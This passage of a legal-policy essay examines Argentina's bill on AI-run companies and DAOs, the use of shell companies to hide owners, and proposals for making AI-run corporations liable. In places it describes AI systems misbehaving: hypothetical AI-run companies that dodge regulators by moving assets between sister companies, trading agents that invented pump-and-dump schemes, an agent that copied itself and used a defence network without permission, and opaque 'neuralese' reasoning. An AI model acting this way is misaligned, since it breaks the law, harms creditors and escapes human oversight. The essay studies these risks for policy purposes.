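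The strictest rules concern the identity of token holders. The protocol must let only people who have passed due diligence checks acquire or transfer tokens, and it must always link each token to its holder's identity. The registry can refuse or cancel the registration of a DAO that fails to do this, and removing the checks from the protocol dissolves the DAO. If the DAO has to register with the Financial Information Unit, Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its legal representatives must serve as compliance officer. The identity rules would prevent the anonymous token trading that many existing DAOs depend on.

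| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At least one person or company | At least one, and the system must identify every token holder |
| Who may manage | A human being, or a company that designates one | The protocol |
| Who signs | A manager with power to represent the company, or a human representative in an SAS | A human legal representative |
| Who pays for harm | The company | The DAO |
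| When the human pays | For negligence or intentional wrongdoing | For intentional wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the founding document or instructions |

The bill also bars DAOs from managing other companies. An automated company could manage one, but it would have to designate a human being. These limits apply to the management of Argentine companies, so they would not stop Helm Automatizada from becoming the sole director of Dahl Holdings in the BVI. Even then, Helm would normally have a human manager of its own.

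### Will, fault and proof

Company law usually treats the will of the people who act for a company as the company's own. When software acts instead, the law needs another way to connect the act to the company. Article 262 makes a DAO liable for its obligations and for any harm it causes, including through acts that the protocol carries out automatically. Article 14 mentions only harm. If Helm's agent ordered €200,000 of market data and Dahl refused to pay, the supplier would have to rely on general rules, probably by arguing that Helm's manager had authorised the agent to place orders. A court would probably agree, but legislators could remove the doubt by extending article 14 to obligations.

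Fault matters most when the company cannot pay the claim. Suppose Helm's agent loses €5 million of a client's savings and Helm has €10,000. Article 14 does not make the client's claim against Helm depend on anyone's fault, but to recover more than €10,000 the client needs a human defendant. Under article 101, managers are liable only for negligence or intent, and the article protects those who make business decisions in good faith with enough information. A manager who had tested the agent and limited its trades might owe nothing. One who never checked it would be in a weaker position than the directors in Weavering, because ordinary negligence would be enough for liability.

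The client could also try to hold Dahl liable under article 3, which lets a court disregard the company if someone used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The client would not have to prove fraudulent intent, which helps when the person behind the company can blame the software. Delaware's draft law on companies managed by AI, by contrast, would give extra protection to the owner of an adequately funded company. But judges must apply article 3 restrictively, and it is unclear whether starting a risky business with €10,000 would be enough to justify it.

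The bill is weakest on evidence. Article 14 does not require an automated company to keep records of what its agent did or why, which a client would need to show that a manager ignored warning signs. A DAO's digital records must allow someone to reconstruct its financial position, which would show that money had left but not necessarily why the protocol sent it. Officials may not inspect parts of the protocol that trade secrecy or intellectual property law protects unless a court orders it.

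Mauricio París raises a more basic objection in *La propuesta de Milei de empresas sin humanos*. He argues that giving full legal personality to entities without conscience, morality or the capacity to suffer surrenders law to technology. But ordinary companies also lack all three, and the bill gives personality to the company, not to the model it uses. His objection is stronger against a DAO, which may have no manager who fears a lawsuit.

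### Investment and impunity

Milei set out his reasons for the bill in the *Financial Times*. He wants to attract AI firms by deregulating AI, cutting taxes and allowing machines to manage companies, according to Jaureguy's *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (2026). *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (Diario Panorama, 2026), an article by a supporter, presents the reform as a way to attract investment in the digital economy. With this bill, a head of state is openly engaging in the competition for registrations that LoPucki described.

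Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to think automated companies would be less safe. He may be right about everyday errors, since a careful model could outperform directors who sign without reading. But even safer companies would cause some losses, and his comparison does not address who would pay for them.

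*Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026) reports that experts told the news agency EFE the bill was an unprecedented leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The story describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI, which article 14 does not do. El Mostrador's version (2026) adds that Milei promised "limited liability" for AI companies at the United Nations and to business leaders in New York that week. That promise sounds more generous than the text, because members of nearly every type of company in the bill already have limited liability.

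The charge of impunity is therefore exaggerated for automated companies with a competent human manager. It is stronger when applied to DAOs, and to how both would be formed. In Delaware a committee could reject a dangerous plan, but in Argentina nobody would examine the software before registration. Registries would have 24 hours from the filing to check an SAS's formal requirements and register it, and article 2 forbids them to add their own conditions.

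*The Economist* criticised the plan in August. Milei shared the article with evident pride, according to La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026).

### A rival bill

Marcela Pagano, a member of the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, accepts that the companies law needs modernising but wants a responsible human behind every company. Her slogan is "Argentina 24 hours, but without phantom companies". Her bill, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, DAOs and registration within 24 hours.

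Under Pagano's bill, Helm would have to appoint a compliance officer, a human living in Argentina who is responsible for the software's lawful operation and for Helm's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, managers and members who tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for debts that arose during it. This would give Dahl a reason to fill the post even if no official checked.

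The bill would also require Helm to identify every human who owns more than ten per cent of it, directly or through other companies or trusts, or who controls it by any means. The registry could not treat an application as complete without these names. A DAO that failed to identify its beneficial owners would lose limited liability. If it also had no human contact person, those who ran the protocol in practice or benefited from it would be personally liable for the DAO's debts.

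Pagano's proposal also covers evidence and compensation, which the government's article 14 leaves largely to other rules. Companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. Larger or riskier automated companies would need liability insurance. Regulators could also demand capital, a guarantee or insurance from any company that holds other people's assets, a rule particularly well suited to software-run trustees.

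The bill should define the compliance officer's liability more clearly. Read literally, it would make the officer owe Helm's taxes, which few sensible people would accept for a salary. But it also presumes that the officer was diligent if Helm voluntarily registers its critical systems and keeps the entry up to date, which makes sense only if liability depends on fault. If the literal reading applied, companies might fill the post with nominees who have no assets to lose.

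### Where the bill stands

The government's bill went first to the Senate, where it stalled after the June hearing. The ruling party revived the committee debate in August despite criticism (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). Company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs then gave evidence (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento*).

On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would amend the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, said she wanted much firmer responsibility for automated companies, with "physical" persons answerable for them. She said the management body would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concluded that a fully automated company would no longer be possible.

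A legal person can be another company, so the amendment would guarantee a human being only if article 92 also became compulsory for every type of company, including the SAS. The competence requirement would be a more substantial change, because the original text requires a manager but not one who understands the software.

The bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation committee when El Día reported the change. EFE still described it as a bill on 27 September, and there is no sign of a vote since then. If Congress passes it, the law will take effect 180 days after publication.

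### The legal representative as a nominee

A DAO's legal representative would have much in common with a nominee director. Both put a human name on a public register and sign for decisions they did not make, though a DAO's decisions may come from a program. Whoever hires them may care little about their judgement.

A nominee director in the BVI or Cayman owes all the duties of a director, whatever the private arrangement. Under article 257 of the bill, by contrast, an SAS's representative must follow the management body's instructions and is liable only for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the founding document or instructions. Article 262 applies the same limits on liability to a DAO's representative. These grounds do not include carelessness. A representative who refused a foolish but lawful instruction could therefore be liable, while one who carried it out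 probably would not be.

Claimants' one promising argument would rest on article 91, which requires representatives as well as managers to act with the diligence of a good businessman. Signing a ruinous contract unread might therefore count as a breach of the law. The representative would answer that this reading makes the limits in article 257 pointless, and that article 91 applies to DAOs only where it is compatible with their special rules. If the court agreed with the representative, Maja and the other hotel owners would have no claim against that person, even though they would know who had signed away their storm fund.

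## How layers of companies hide the person in control

A claimant who knows which human signed for a company may still not know who controls it. Finding that person is hardest when ownership, management and assets are spread over entities in several countries, so that no single court or regulator has authority over all of them. This is called jurisdictional layering.

Some people conceal their ownership for lawful reasons. The British guidance *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services* gives the example of property developers who use nominees to keep landowners from learning of their plans and bargaining harder. It adds that firms covered by the money-laundering rules must still understand who ultimately owns the companies they deal with. Nominees cause serious trouble when nobody along the chain has found out who the owner is.

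### A debt traced through four countries

Suppose Maja Dahl pays €900,000 to Larkspur Trading Ltd for prefabricated rooms to extend her hotel. The rooms never arrive and Larkspur stops replying. Viktor Lund controls the company, but Maja has never heard of him. She has only the number of the London bank account she paid.

English courts can order a bank to give a fraud victim records that help trace the money, so Maja's lawyers apply for such an order. The records list the payments out of the account and the people who could authorise them. Her money went to another company's account within two days. Larkspur is a BVI company with a director in Panama, and the form that should name its owner lists only a trust in the Cayman Islands. The bank accepted the form, though a careful bank would have asked which human being controlled the trust.

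The lawyers then ask a BVI court to order Larkspur's registered agent to disclose its files. The police would instead request mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state collects evidence for another. The agent should have the register of shareholders and identity documents for the owner. Its file confirms that a Cayman trust company holds the shares, but the only client listed is a Panamanian law firm. If the agent never asked whom that firm was acting for, its files will not contain that information, even if a court orders their disclosure.

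Larkspur's director, Rosa Vega, is a clerk at the law firm. An English judge cannot compel her to leave Panama and give evidence, but can send a letter of request asking a Panamanian court to question her. She may know who sent the papers she signed, or only that her employer told her to sign them. The firm may also claim legal privilege over its files. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank study of large-scale corruption, reports that lawyers often claim it when investigators ask about companies the lawyers set up, although some countries have removed the privilege for lawyers who act as financial intermediaries.

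Maja still has to find out who controls the trust. Few countries have a register of trusts comparable to a company register, so she needs another order, from a Cayman court, against the trust company. Its papers should name the settlor and the beneficiaries and include any letter of wishes. If they name Lund, she has a defendant. But the settlor on paper could be another clerk and the beneficiary a charity, while Lund instructs the trustee by telephone. For this reason the World Bank argues that beneficial ownership should depend on who actually controls a company and benefits from it, not on a formal position or a percentage of the shares.

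By now Maja has paid lawyers in four countries, and most of the orders depended on information from an earlier one. Any of the people she approached might have warned Lund, who could have moved the money again. The World Bank recommends that every country require someone resident there to hold ownership details for each company formed under its law. If the BVI agent had held an accurate record like this, it could have given her Lund's name, and she would not have needed the evidence from Panama and Cayman to find him.

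### Clerks on thousands of boards

Vega is fictional, but the Panama Papers contain many people like her. These 11.5 million leaked documents, which journalists began reporting on in 2016, came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that formed companies for clients around the world. The firm charged extra to supply nominee directors, and the Miami Herald found that one such director could sit on the boards of hundreds or thousands of companies. Owners often wanted directors who knew nothing about the business, so secretaries, housewives and Burger King cooks were suitable.

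Panama's public registry listed Leticia Montoya, a clerk at the law firm Mossack Fonseca, in 10,967 companies, according to Panamá América. To review each one once a year, she would have had to examine thirty a day, every day. The firm reportedly charged $150 per company per year for nominee directors (Panamá América's *Mossack Fonseca*). In Nicaragua, Confidencial reported that Montoya chaired the board of a Panamanian company connected to former president Arnoldo Alemán, whom the next government accused of corruption.

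A nominee's ignorance of the owner matters more when the firm that supplied her does not know either. Mossack Fonseca often did not, according to the ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that investigated its leaked files. Re:Baltica's *Inside the fall of Mossack Fonseca* reports that two months after the firm discovered the breach, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70 per cent of its 28,500 active BVI companies, or of 75 per cent of its 10,500 in Panama. An investigator with a court order would not have found the owners' names in those companies' files.

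Nominee directors can also live outside the country where their companies are registered. *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements*, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, describes a group of New Zealand companies suspected of facilitating crime abroad. New Zealanders based in Vanuatu ran the firm that formed the companies, and the firm supplied nominee directors who lived in Vanuatu, Panama and the Seychelles. New Zealand's police would have needed help from those three countries to question the directors.

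### The World Bank's corruption cases

*The Puppet Masters* examined 150 corruption cases involving about $50 billion in total. Companies helped hide the proceeds in 128 cases, and more than half of those involved a shell company. About one scheme in seven used a business with real operations, whose ordinary income could disguise the illicit money. Where ownership information was available, a professional such as a lawyer or a formation firm had usually set up or managed the company. All the cases had come to investigators' attention, so the figures describe failed or exposed schemes better than successful ones.

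In 2002 Kenya's government had a French bid of €6 million for a new passport printing system. It instead signed a contract for €31.89 million with Anglo-Leasing and Finance, a British shell company with a post office box in Liverpool. Anglo-Leasing proposed to subcontract the work to the French bidder, and leaked material suggested that senior politicians planned to keep the difference. The investigation failed because nobody could establish who controlled Anglo-Leasing.

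People used corporate directors to hide owners long before anyone thought of running those directors with software. Raul Salinas, the brother of a former Mexican president, moved $100 million in questionable assets to the United States with Citibank's help between 1992 and 1994. Citibank set up a company called Trocca to hold them. Three Panamanian companies that had existed since 1979 became Trocca's board, and a Cayman company became a principal shareholder. No document identified Salinas as the owner of the accounts. If Henrik Dahl used Helm Ltd as a director, Helm would play the same role as the three Panamanian companies.

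The World Bank also compared company registries with formation firms and banks as places to look for the owner. Registries mostly store what people send them and rarely check it. Formation firms and banks can be more useful because they deal with the client for years. One investigator said that a registry could provide only a name, while a service provider would also have telephone numbers, family details and information about property. In most cases of misuse, however, the intermediary had been negligent, wilfully blind or complicit.

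### Testing the formation firms

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe an experiment that tested whether company formation firms ask customers who they are. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 consultants who wanted a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons. Each email asked about the price and which identity documents the firm required.

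The researchers randomly assigned each firm a version of the email. In the low-risk comparison version, the customer came from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, the customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the customer worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country that the researchers associated with terrorism. Other versions described the international rules, mentioned penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups' answers to the wording of the email.

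A reply met the international standard if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document. Of the firms' replies, 48 per cent fell short, and 22 per cent asked for no identification. On average, a customer would have to approach 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or about 8 in rich countries to get one offer of an anonymous company. No firm in Cayman or Jersey offered one. In the separate American sample, 41.5 per cent of firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample.

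Telling firms about the rules made no significant difference, so ignorance did not cause the low compliance. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, reduced the share of emails to American firms that produced an anonymous offer from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. In the international sample, firms asked the low-risk customer for certified documents in 18.9 per cent of cases but the suspicious procurement consultant in only 15.2 per cent, the opposite of what regulators intended. The supposed terrorist received fewer anonymous offers, but firms also asked him for certified documents less often.

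Most emails went unanswered, which might mean that firms were quietly avoiding suspicious customers. The researchers tested this by sending a harmless question to firms that had never replied, and more than 90 per cent ignored that too. Nobody in the study bought a company, so some firms that did not ask for identification by email might have wanted a passport before they filed the papers.

The strict replies from tax havens are consistent with the gaps in Mossack Fonseca's files. The experiment tested what a firm would ask of a stranger who wrote to it directly, but Mossack Fonseca also took clients through lawyers elsewhere and depended on those lawyers to pass on the documents. Lund, who came through a Panamanian law firm, would have benefited from these gaps.

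The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Result of the email | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

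They treat the apparent decline as tentative, because the second list of firms was different and some domestic firms may never answer foreigners. Still, it is hard to find any improvement over a decade in which governments passed many new rules. The same paper compared the first round with a measure of how strict each country's laws were in 2010. Strictness accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in how firms behaved, although the paper calls the relationship relatively strong.

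Banks did little better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked internationally connected banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies, and the banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers. So it was not just bad luck for Maja that Lund's bank accepted an incomplete form.

### What governments have done

The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who owns and controls a company. Recommendation 25 does the same for trusts. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards, but the World Bank found very low compliance with both recommendations in assessments of 159 countries.

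The FATF tightened Recommendation 24 in March 2022. A public body, not just the company itself, must now hold ownership information unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. Countries must also control nominees by making them disclose whom they act for, licensing them or banning them. A 2023 revision of Recommendation 25 brought the rules for trusts closer to those for companies but did not require every country to create a register of trusts.

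Britain opened a public register of company owners in 2016. For years nobody checked the entries, and Findley and colleagues found one for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and owners. These checks should remove invented people, but they only confirm that a person exists, so Vega could pass one and still be a front for Lund.

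The BVI has required companies to file ownership details with its registrar since 2025, and a Cayman law in force since 2024 requires companies to keep such details through a local service provider. Neither territory lets the public search this information, as Britain does. The police can get it more easily than before, but a creditor such as Maja has no automatic right to see it and may still need a court order.

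The United States has instead narrowed its ownership reporting rules. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, from January 2024 about 32 million companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only about 20,000 foreign companies registered there still have to report, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). These companies do not have to name their American owners.

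FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information it held on Americans. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) defends the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners that does not compromise national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, arguing that FinCEN had exceeded its powers and asking the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the deletion had begun. Also in October, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act itself, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The act remains in force, but because of the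 exemption it applies to very few companies.

A criminal could have lied in a report to FinCEN, but the lie would have been an offence that prosecutors could use against him. If Lund had formed Larkspur in Delaware, no federal database would now have to include his name. American banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, but if Larkspur banked in London, that check would happen outside the United States. The Treasury's assurance about security is hard to accept, given how few questions American formation firms asked in the experiment.

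### When the nominee is software

If Larkspur's director were Helm Ltd and an AI model made Helm's decisions, Maja would reach the same point in the trail and find nobody like Rosa Vega to question.

A human nominee gives an investigator several advantages. A court can summon Vega, and lying to the court would be a crime. As a director, she risks a claim like the one in the Weavering case. Prosecutors can offer her leniency in exchange for naming Lund, or she might become frightened or angry and come forward on her own. These advantages are smaller if she knows only who employs her. The Panama Papers show a preference for directors who knew little, which suggests that owners already understood this risk.

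Software cannot give evidence under oath, and the threat of prison does not affect it. An investigator could ask the model who instructed it, but it may not have access to its earlier conversations, and a court would have little reason to treat its answer as testimony. There may instead be logs of the instructions the model received and the actions it took, which could be much better evidence than Vega's memory. They might show an instruction from Lund's account at 9.14 on a Tuesday to send Maja's €900,000 abroad, and the transfer four minutes later.

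| | Human nominee | Software nominee |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court question it? | Yes, sometimes only through a foreign court | No, but it can order whoever holds the logs to produce them |
| Can prosecutors put pressure on it? | Yes | No, only on the people and companies around it |
| What evidence does it provide? | Memory, emails and signed papers | Possibly a complete record of instructions and actions |
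| How could the evidence be lost? | Silence, forgetting or lies | Deletion, alteration or never having been recorded |
| What might lead to the owner? | Whoever hired and paid the nominee | Whoever gave the instructions or pays for the computing |

Whether the logs help Maja depends on who keeps them. If Lund runs the model on his own server, he can delete them as soon as he hears about her lawsuit, or never record anything. A commercial AI company would probably have its own records and a payment card on file, which could be more useful than anything in Vega's desk. But the model's supplier, the company that rents out the servers and the business that set up the AI agent may be in three different countries. Maja would need a court order for each, as well as those for the bank, the agent and the trust company. Her lawyers should ask for an order preserving the logs before Lund learns of the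 claim.

A log also identifies an account, not the person using it. If Lund opened the account in Vega's name, the investigator would have to question her after all. The log would still help Maja prove what Larkspur did. But if Lund had only told the model to maximise returns, he could deny intending a fraud, the difficulty LoPucki foresaw for prosecutors.

Software would also remove the distinction that the World Bank's investigators relied on between shell companies and operating businesses, which have employees to interview and minutes to read. A company run by AI agents could have real customers and income but no employee who knows anything. One clerk could already lend her name to 10,967 companies, and software could run such companies as well as sign for them, as discussed in the section on AI-run companies that multiply across borders.

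The FATF's controls on nominees depend on the nominee being able to disclose an employer, hold a licence or obey a ban. Software can't do these things, so the duties would have to fall on the company that holds the office and the firm that supplies the system. A legislature could adapt the World Bank's proposal and require the registered agent to keep a current copy of the logs and the verified name of everyone who can change the model's instructions. Maja could then obtain the logs and names with her BVI order. But the registered agent would have to collect them before anything went wrong, which Mossack Fonseca did not manage to do with its clients' names.

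## AI-run companies that multiply across borders

Leticia Montoya, the clerk whose name appeared in the records of 10,967 Panamanian companies, signed papers for them but could not have managed them. Software could manage that many companies and form new ones whenever it needed them. LoPucki warned of this in 2018. By late 2026 other writers disagreed about the remedy. Some want a human in control of every company, others want to make AI-run companies liable in their own right, and others would make the developer of the underlying model pay much of the damages.

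### Sister companies in the Marshall Islands

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, oppose legal personality for AI in any form. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that companies run by software would indirectly give AI much the same powers. Companies have acquired many rights over the centuries, and Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would inherit them all. Strictly, the company would still hold the rights, but the AI would decide how to use them, including the right to go to court.

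They call such a business a "machine corporation", or M-corp. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their main scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many fake identities on a network, except that each identity here would be a genuine company.

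If Viktor Lund had controlled 3,000 such companies instead of Larkspur Trading and a Cayman trust, his software could have passed Maja Dahl's €900,000 through ten of them in an afternoon. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to keep money from creditors, but Maja would first have had to find each new holder. She needed months and lawyers in four countries to follow the much shorter chain he used.

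In this hypothetical scenario, the Marshall Islands' requirement to name a human owner would stop Lund only if the one firm that handles the registrations objected to the same passport number appearing 3,000 times.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run companies as less of a concern, because states can dissolve the companies they create and so already have an off-switch. This works for a single company, but an American or European regulator cannot dissolve one created in the Marshall Islands. If the Marshall Islands dissolved it, the software could carry on through a sister company the next day.

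### Expected profit and expected fine

An M-corp that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution at worst. Hoel and Aguirre therefore expect it to break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A competitor run by people also has to consider the risk that one of them goes to prison.

Suppose a company could earn €2 million by selling investments without a licence, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined €6 million. The expected fine is €1.2 million, so a company run by software would gain €800,000 on average. A human director would also face a risk of prison. If that risk is 10 per cent and she would not serve the sentence for less than €10 million, she will refuse or ask for a bonus of about €1 million, which would turn the scheme into a loss.

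| | Human director, ample assets | Software, ample assets | Software, €300,000 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from breaking the rule | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Fine the state can collect | €6,000,000 | €6,000,000 | €300,000 |
| Expected fine, at 20 per cent | €1,200,000 | €1,200,000 | €60,000 |
| Cost of the prison risk | €1,000,000 | None | None |
| Average result | Loss of €200,000 | Gain of €800,000 | Gain of €1,940,000 |

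A fine above €10 million would deter the software company with ample assets. It would make no difference to the company in the last column, which has sent its profits to a sister company and has only €300,000 to lose. Prison would not always solve the problem either, since a human director of that company would still come out €940,000 ahead. With these figures, hiding the assets weakens deterrence slightly more than removing the human does, and people have long hidden assets in shell companies.

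The calculation assumes software that pursues only profit. Developers train many models to refuse to break the law, but training for profit can produce the behaviour that Hoel and Aguirre fear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite an experiment in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed "pump-and-dump" schemes without being asked, driving up a price and then selling.

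Proving an offence would also be harder. A company's guilt usually depends on what its employees intended, but evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in reasoning logs that could run to billions of documents. Prosecutors could use AI to search them. A more serious obstacle is that some developers are training models to reason in formats that people can't easily read, which researchers call "neuralese". Hoel and Aguirre would ban such reasoning and make the developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. The presumption of intent in Delaware's draft law would also get around this problem.

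### Companies as a way of counting agents

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein agree that AI agents are hard to hold responsible, and conclude that agents should operate through companies built for the purpose.

They begin with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection, and the agent launches seventeen copies of itself, which query several other models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. To punish anyone, a court would first have to work out which agent acted and for whom.

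Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human, much as a bank identifies its customers. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They want thick identification as well because the human may be dead, bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful owner cannot watch every decision. They compare an AI agent to a shop worker who commits a murder. The law can punish the worker as well as the shop, since the worker could most easily have prevented the murder.

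They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would have legal effect only if each carried a secure digital certificate identifying the company. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to €500 on market data. If an A-corp had sold Maja her hotel rooms, she could have used the certificate on the contract to trace the company and its human owners.

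That covers thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on the agents' own incentives:

1. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, above all computing power, because it cannot run without it.
2. The A-corp owns those resources. If the manager shares control with an agent that has different goals, that agent may spend them on its own projects or commit an offence for which the A-corp gets the blame.
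3. The manager therefore gives broad powers only to agents that share its goals, audits them, and tests new ones before trusting them.
4. As a result, the company's actions consistently serve one set of goals, and a court can treat it as a single actor.
5. If the company harms someone, it must pay damages out of the resources it needs for those goals. It will therefore take precautions, even if none of its agents cares about the law.

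According to the selection argument, agents wrongly trusted by a manager will waste the company's money. The company will fall behind its competitors and close when it can no longer pay for computing power. In the long run, the surviving A-corps will be those that happened to organise themselves well, so the result does not depend on every manager being competent. People who deal with the failing companies in the meantime may still lose money.

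Arbel and colleagues present an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This supports the idea that agents respond to incentives, but it does not show that thousands of competing companies would sort themselves as the selection argument predicts.

The last step is difficult because damages deter a company only if paying them sets back its goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either of them gets what she wants. When Betty does something wrong, Anna confesses and gives all her property to Betty so that no court can seize it. The law can deter them only by punishing both.

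Two A-corps that run on the same model with the same goals would be in the twins' position, but their separate certificates would make them look unrelated. Ownership records would connect them if one person owned both, but two separate owners might never have heard of each other. Selection could also favour A-corps that hide their assets from courts, because they keep more computing power than those that pay their debts.

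Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related case for giving AIs some legal rights directly. They argue that many small, profitable dealings with humans would give both sides a reason to stay peaceful. The A-corp depends on much the same premise, that a party with a future to protect will behave better. Lund's companies would have no such future if he formed each one for a single fraud.

### A thousand companies and one model

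In the abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank observes that an owner can create AI entities for almost nothing, and so can divide a business among many of them with very little money in each. Rules that require each company to hold some capital then become ineffective.

A firm with €10 million might supply an AI-run corporate director to each of 1,000 family companies. If one director's mistake costs a family €2 million, the firm can pay in full. But if the owner splits the firm into 1,000 companies, Helm 1 to Helm 1,000, each with €10,000 and one client, and Helm 417 makes the same mistake, the family recovers only €10,000, or 0.5% of its loss. It cannot claim the owner's other €9.99 million. A legal minimum of €10,000 per company would not help, because all 1,000 already hold that much. A minimum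 of €2 million would protect the family, but the owner would then need €2 billion, and the requirement would also shut out anyone with one small, honest company.

Zucca would instead combine the liability of all entities under common control, which would give the family a claim against the whole €10 million. The shared model would still be a weakness, because if it misreads a new tax law, 100 directors might make the same €2 million mistake in the same week.

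| | Total loss | Money available | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one mistake | €2 million | €10 million | All |
| 1,000 companies, one mistake | €2 million | €10,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| 1,000 companies with combined liability, one mistake | €2 million | €10 million | All |
| 1,000 companies with combined liability, 100 identical mistakes | €200 million | €10 million | 5 per cent |

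Insurance works best when a few customers have losses while the others keep paying premiums, but a shared mistake can cause losses for many customers at once. Regulation often requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of possible years. If the tax mistake had a 0.4 per cent chance of happening in any year, it could fall outside that standard, and an insurer might hold the same capital whether or not anybody had tried to prevent it. Zucca therefore thinks solvency rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

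He therefore looks to the developer, who can fix the defect for everyone but bears only a small part of the harm under current rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans together and sells investors the right to the repayments. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5 per cent of the risk so that it has reason to lend carefully. People harmed by AI companies are worse placed than those investors because they cannot price the risk they carry.

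In the example, a test that would prevent the tax mistake saves €800,000 a year on average, which is 0.4 per cent of €200 million. If the test costs €500,000 a year, it is worth running. But a developer that bears 5 per cent of the loss saves only €40,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to run the test. Zucca concludes that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear all the harm its defects cause. He would also require developers to hold capital to cover these losses.

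Holding the model's developer liable is more persuasive than capital rules for each company, because an owner can create new companies far more easily than new frontier models. Liability is harder to apply when the developer has published the model's weights and the owner has retrained it, since a court would have to decide whose work caused the mistake. The developer might also be in a country whose courts would not enforce the judgment.

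### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from answering a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own, Markovic reports. If Helm 417's client lived in Los Angeles and sued Helm, its owner and the developer, none of them could make that argument. According to *From Slaves to Synths?*, a manufacturer could make a similar argument if AI became a legal person, claiming that the machine itself should pay.

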